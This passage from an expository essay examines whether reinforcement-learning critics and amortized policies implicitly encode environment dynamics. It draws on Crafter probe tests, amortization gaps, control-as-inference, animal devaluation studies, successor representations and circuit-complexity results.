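In ordinary play this inference is sensible, because an agent with a full inventory usually has fewer rewards left to earn. But it can conflict with the rules of the game. The agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically values a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe lower than one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory's influence. The critic may be treating the pickaxe as a sign that the agent has already earned the reward for its first stone.

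### Knowing when a reward is available

The diamond test shows that the critic's value usually reflects whether a reward is available. A critic can do this without any information about which state an action leads to. For example, its formula could start at 0.3, subtract 0.1 if the agent has an iron pickaxe, and add 1 if the agent has the pickaxe and is facing a diamond. The version with both would get 1.2 and the other three would get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so this formula would pass the test every time.

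Even simpler formulas could pass the test. If the critic added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe, the version with both would still rank highest, although the formula doesn't link the two. The test rules this out only if a pickaxe without a diamond lowers the value. The inventory results make that likely, but Naderi and colleagues report only the overall ordering for diamonds. A better test would check whether the pickaxe raises the value more when there is a diamond than when there isn't.

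The choice of states also matters. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the agent was one action away from the reward. The edits mainly changed the immediate reward r in the Bellman equation, while the argument for a world model concerns the transition probabilities P. A critic could learn these orderings because a reward of 1 repeatedly followed the same combination of features. This would fit the study's finding that the critic's orderings improved during training once the agent began collecting the relevant item.

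The water and food tests are somewhat better evidence, because the agent was five steps from drinking or eating and the benefit to its health would come later. They show that the critic's values summarize delayed consequences, as any accurate value function must. But thirst, poor health and visible water occur together many times in training, and a combination of these features would again be enough to produce these values. The study examined only the critic's output, so it can't show whether the activations encode predicted states. Even if they do, this critic's input includes a state but no action, so it needs to represent only what tends to follow under the agent's own policy.

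One useful test would keep the features the same and change where the agent can go. An experimenter could place a diamond several steps away behind a strip of lava with a single gap, and give the agent an iron pickaxe but nothing to cross the lava with. In a second version, the gap would lead to a dead end. Both versions would contain the same objects at the same distance, so a critic that responds only to the presence of a diamond and a pickaxe would value them equally, while one that accounts for where moves lead would value the first more highly. The layouts should differ from those in training, because a large network could otherwise learn to recognize common arrangements of lava.

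A stronger test would resemble the experiment with the rats and the devalued pellets. The experimenter would change the outcome of one event, for example by making a certain kind of plant poisonous, and retrain the critic only on states where the agent is about to eat it. The critic would then evaluate states several steps earlier, without any new experience of them. If it predicts that the agent will reach the plant and uses the plant's new value, its estimates for those earlier states should fall at once. If it has only stored a separate result for each combination of features, they should stay roughly the same. Retraining can also shift the critic's estimates for states that merely look similar to the retrained ones, so the experimenter would need to compare the earlier states with equally similar ones that don't lead to the agent eating the plant.

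## Amortized inference as a description of values and policies

A chess network that plays without search produces an answer in one pass that a search would need many steps to find. This can be called amortized inference, because the network does a long calculation in advance and reuses the result to answer many later questions. On this description, values and policies are the results of past reasoning about consequences. It leaves open whether those results still contain the dynamics they came from.

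### Answers worked out in advance

Inference here means calculating the posterior, which is the probability of each possible explanation or answer given what one has observed. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) points out that most algorithms for this are memoryless, so answering the same question a second time takes as much computation as the first. It describes amortized inference as the problem of reusing earlier inferences flexibly to answer related questions. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) similarly describes doing computation at the start so that later answers come quickly.

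Gershman and Goodman looked for this reuse in people. They told 146 participants that an enemy was trying to bribe a hierarchy of military officers. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior defected, and 0.3 otherwise. One group answered an easier question before a harder one that contained it as a step. Their answers to the easier question helped predict their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was not significant in the group that saw the harder question first.

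Temporal-difference learning reuses answers in a similar way, since it treats the stored value of the next state as a finished sub-calculation.

Gershman and Goodman note that storing complex inferences saves more computation but takes up more memory, and that an inference need not be stored if simpler stored pieces can be combined to produce it. A transition model consists of simple pieces that an agent can combine to answer many questions, but the agent must repeat the computation each time. An action value is an already computed answer to one question. The successor representation, which predicts discounted future visits to each state, lies between the two because it has already combined the transitions but not the rewards.

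### The amortization gap

Answering in advance reduces accuracy, and *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured by how much. In a variational autoencoder, one network learns to generate images from a short list of hidden numbers. A second network, the encoder, takes an image and gives a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it.

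The encoder's distribution can differ from the true posterior for two reasons. The permitted type of distribution may be unable to match the posterior's shape, which causes the approximation gap. The encoder may also fail to produce the best distribution of that type for a particular image, which causes the amortization gap. To separate the two, Cremer and colleagues optimized the distribution for each image individually, without the encoder. The improvement over the encoder's distribution is the amortization gap.

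For models with a simple type of distribution, the two gaps were about equal on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the amortization gap was 37.5 nats (a unit of log probability) and the approximation gap was 14.8. The encoder had been trained on these images, so its errors weren't just due to unfamiliar inputs. On pictures of clothing, a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 4.2 to 3.1 nats.

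A distilled policy has a similar gap between its answer for a position and the answer the search would give. The missed chess puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues are examples, since the search strongly favoured the winning moves. Both gaps can be reduced by starting from the network's answer and improving it for each case. Cremer and colleagues describe earlier work that does this with the encoder's answer, much as AlphaZero's search starts from the network's move probabilities.

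### A policy as a posterior over actions

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) treats a policy as an inference by adding an imaginary yes-or-no event, called success, to each time step. Success has probability exp(r(s,a)), where all rewards are zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37. The policy is then the posterior over actions, given the current state and success at every step from now on.

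Let β(s,a) be the probability of success from now on after taking action a in state s, and β(s′) the same probability starting from the next state. Without discounting,

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′)

If the agent has no prior preference between actions, the posterior probability of each action is proportional to β(s,a). Levine defines Q as the logarithm of β(s,a), so the policy is a softmax over Q with a temperature of 1. When each action has only one possible outcome, Q satisfies the usual Bellman equation with a soft maximum over actions instead of a hard one.

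When outcomes are uncertain, the exact posterior can favor an action that is worse on average. Suppose neither of two actions has an immediate cost. Action a always leads to a state worth −1, while b leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. On average, b is much worse, at −5. But the state worth 0 always succeeds, so b has a 0.50 probability of success, compared with only 0.37 for a. The exact posterior therefore chooses b 58% of the time.

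Levine attributes this to an assumption that the agent has some control over its luck. Given that b succeeded, it almost certainly led to the good state, so the posterior's dynamics are more favourable than the real ones. The solution is to hold P fixed and find the policy closest to the posterior under that restriction. Q then uses the ordinary average over next states, and the probability of b falls to about 2%. In environments with uncertain outcomes, a sensible policy therefore only approximates the posterior.

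This inference treats the action as unknown and the dynamics as given. An agent learning by trial and error doesn't know the dynamics, and inferring them is a separate problem. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) emphasizes that reinforcement learning means controlling an unknown system and proposes a modified version of Levine's framework.

### Where the description fits

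Amortized inference describes distilled search well because the network imitates the output of a slow search procedure. Engineers can also run the search on a new position and compare its output with the network's.

Amortized inference is a looser description of values learned from experience, because a TD agent has no slow procedure to imitate and no model to consult. One could argue that the environment takes the place of the model, since each action draws a sample from P, so training amortizes the work of gathering experience as well as the work of calculation. Batch TD strengthens this reply, because it converges to the values that a planner would calculate from the fitted model. But this shows only that the agent's values match the result of an inference that the agent never carried out.

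We can also infer little about what happens inside a network from the fact that it is amortized. Training a network to give quick answers doesn't prevent it from learning to calculate them with a partial model. A direct method, the opposite of an amortized one, works out each answer when it is needed. The Sokoban agent does some of both, since it learned its weights in advance but improves its plan while it stands still. Even a single pass through Leela includes some look-ahead.

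### What an amortized map retains

A small example shows how much an amortized map can leave out. A machine has a warning light, and a technician has learned a rule: if the light is on, the probability of a fault is 80%, and if it is off, 20%. The rule is a complete set of answers to the question "Is there a fault?" It is correct for both of these machines:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
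| How often the light is on | 50% | 90% |
| How often there is a fault | 50% | 74% |
| Light on when there is a fault | 80% | 97% |
| Light on when there is no fault | 20% | 69% |
| **Fault when the light is on** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Fault when the light is off** | **20%** | **20%** |

On the second machine, for example, the light is on and there is a fault 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). There is a fault with the light off another 2% of the time, so the light is on in 72/74, or 97%, of faults. The machines work very differently, but nobody could use the technician's rule to tell them apart.

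The difference matters when something changes. Suppose better maintenance reduces the frequency of faults to 10% on both machines, while the light responds to faults as before. When the light is on, the probability of a fault is now 31% on the first machine and 14% on the second. A technician who knew how each light works could calculate these probabilities, but the rule alone wouldn't be enough, because it is the same for both machines and they need different corrections.

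An observer who knows the original rule and how often the light was on can calculate the rest of the table. The observer can therefore recover the model from the rule with this side information, just as one can sometimes recover transitions from values when the rewards are known.

A policy retains even less information than the posterior it comes from. In Levine's framework, the posterior covers whole trajectories, including the states the agent will pass through. In the two-action example, it would show that if the agent took b and succeeded, it almost certainly reached the good state. To get the policy, one adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that start with each action. The sum over s′ in the formula for β removes the next state, and repeating it removes the later ones. Only the totals of 58% and 42% remain, and many different distributions over trajectories give those totals.

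### Changing the task

An agent that has stored only finished answers should struggle when the question changes. Psychologists and neuroscientists use this prediction to find out what animals and people have stored.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) contrasts cached values, the stored action values of model-free learning, with tree search. Only tree search represents which food an action brings, so only its choices can change as soon as that food loses its appeal.

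As in the experiments by Adams, the rats in their review stopped adjusting to devalued food after long training on one lever, but they still adjusted if they had been trained on two actions that produced different foods. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, kept adjusting even after long training on one lever. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex failed to adjust even after moderate training.

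Daw and colleagues conclude that the brain has both systems and follows the one whose estimates are more certain. If so, a failed devaluation test shows that the animal's behaviour didn't draw on transition knowledge, but the animal may still have it.

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth (r in the Bellman equation), and a second test changes whether the action produces the outcome (P). Drummond and Niv (2024) trace both tests to the psychologist Edward Tolman's theory that animals learn which outcome each action brings. If the theory is right, animals should respond to either change.

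*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that separates the two changes more cleanly. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. For example, A leads to B and then C, which gives a reward of 10, while D leads to E and then F, which gives a reward of 1. In the second phase, participants start from B or E and never see A or D. Either C and F swap rewards, or B now leads to F and E to C. Participants then choose between A and D, and D is the better choice after either change.

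With γ = 0.9, A is originally worth 8.1 and D 0.81. Three kinds of learner would give them these values after the second phase:

| What the learner has stored | After the rewards change | After the transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A 8.1, D 0.81: chooses A | A 8.1, D 0.81: chooses A |
| Successor representation | A 0.81, D 8.1: chooses D | A 8.1, D 0.81: chooses A |
| Transition model | A 0.81, D 8.1: chooses D | A 0.81, D 8.1: chooses D |

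The learner hasn't visited A or D again, so their cached values don't change. The successor representation for A still predicts a visit to C. That prediction gives the right answer when C's reward changes, but the wrong one when B stops leading to C. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, TD learning can use this representation to make choices that look model-based. Passing a reward test therefore doesn't show that an agent has a one-step transition model.

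Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as expected if they used a successor representation. But a learner with a full model could show the same pattern if it updated its transitions more slowly than its rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with an update rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for transitions. In the example, after one new experience of each path, this learner would choose D if the rewards had changed. If the transitions had changed, it would still give B a 70% chance of leading to C, so it would value A at 5.9 and D at 3.0. It would therefore choose A despite having a usable transition model, because it hadn't updated that model enough.

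Applying these tests to artificial agents requires two further precautions. An agent with a replay buffer could replay its old transitions between the second phase and the choice, and update the value of A using the stored step from A to B. Its success would then depend on the buffer as well as on the value function. A goal-conditioned network could also pass a reward test because the new reward is one of the goals it trained on. A convincing test therefore needs a reward or a transition outside the range that training covered.

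### Extracting a model from outdated values

The same example shows that an outsider's success in extracting a model is little evidence that the agent can replan. After the first phase, A, B and C have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and D, E and F have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Because all six values differ, an observer who knows the rewards and the discount factor can divide A's value by 0.9, get 9, and conclude that A leads to B. The observer can recover the rest of the environment in the same way, yet the cached learner fails both tests.

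The observer has a procedure for deriving transitions from values and a planner that can use those transitions, while the learner has neither. Letcher and colleagues likewise supplied both when they planned new movements for the Reacher arm.

Extraction can also misrepresent what the learner has experienced. After the second phase, B's value has fallen to 0.9 and E's has risen to 9, but A's is still 8.1. The observer again divides 8.1 by the discount factor, 0.9, and gets 9, which is now E's value. The extracted model therefore has A leading to E, a step the learner has never seen. This model does explain the learner's preference for A. But if we took it as the learner's belief, as Letcher and colleagues suggest one might, we would have to say that the learner changed its mind about where A leads without any new experience of A, when it is simpler to say that A's value is out of date.

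### When values are harder to compute than the dynamics

A value function can be harder to compute than the environment's dynamics, even though people often describe it as a compression of them. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) prove this in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measuring complexity by the size of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Their result applies to circuits whose depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays fixed as the state descriptions get longer.

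In their first example, a state is a row of n zeros and ones. Each action flips the digits at two chosen positions, and the only reward is for being in the state with all zeros. A small, shallow circuit can calculate the next state, because each digit changes only if its position is one of the two chosen.

Computing the optimal values, however, requires an exponentially large circuit if the depth is fixed, because the circuit must determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping two digits changes the number of ones by two or not at all, so an odd number always stays odd, and the agent can reach the reward only if it starts with an even number. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of environments.

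The restriction on depth is essential, because a circuit that can grow deeper as n increases could tell whether 1,000 digits contain an odd number of ones by combining them in pairs, which takes ten rounds and 999 operations. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the original gap may not be significant, and construct environments with larger gaps. In some, a small, shallow circuit can represent the model, but finding the optimal policy or value is NP-complete, meaning as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. In others, the optimal policy is also simple and only the value is hard to compute.

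Both papers build environments around hard problems. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the gap is typical of randomly chosen environments and whether it exists for deeper circuits. They found a similar pattern in five simulated robot tasks, where small networks approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than the optimal action values. But they had to substitute values learned by another agent for the true optimal ones. They also measured transition error relative to the size of the next state, which can make a prediction of no change look accurate, as with MountainCar.

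These results show that a value function can compress the dynamics, in the sense of discarding information about them, and still require a larger network than a transition model would. The optimal values in the example contain less information than the dynamics. If every action also swapped the third and fourth digits, the number of ones after each action would be the same, and so would every optimal value. Yet those values are harder to compute than the next state.

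This also limits what amortization can achieve. In these environments, a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can't give the exact optimal value for every long state, however much training it gets. A direct method can take more steps on harder questions.

### Implicit knowledge of the dynamics

The case for saying that an amortized network has implicit knowledge of the dynamics is strongest when the network can answer a wide range of questions. If a driver could immediately give the quickest route between any two addresses in a town, including pairs nobody had asked about before, most people would say that the driver knows the town. They wouldn't first ask how the driver's brain stores the routes. A similar case could be made for a network that gave accurate values for every goal, including new ones. Its answers would also contain enough information to determine the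 dynamics under the conditions that Letcher and colleagues describe.

The case against is that memorized solutions are hard to update when the environment changes. If a bridge closes, a driver who knows the streets can change one fact and work out new routes, while a driver who has only memorized routes may have to relearn many of them. In a town with 100 junctions, there are 9,900 routes from one junction to another, and any of them might have used the bridge. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes the same weakness in model-free agents, which have to relearn their policies when the dynamics change.

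The objection seems decisive for a table of cached values trained on one reward, which has the same limits as the dashboard card. It is weaker for a network like the Sokoban agent, which can plan around a wall that an experimenter has just added. That agent also learned in advance, but part of what it learned is how to work out where boxes can go.
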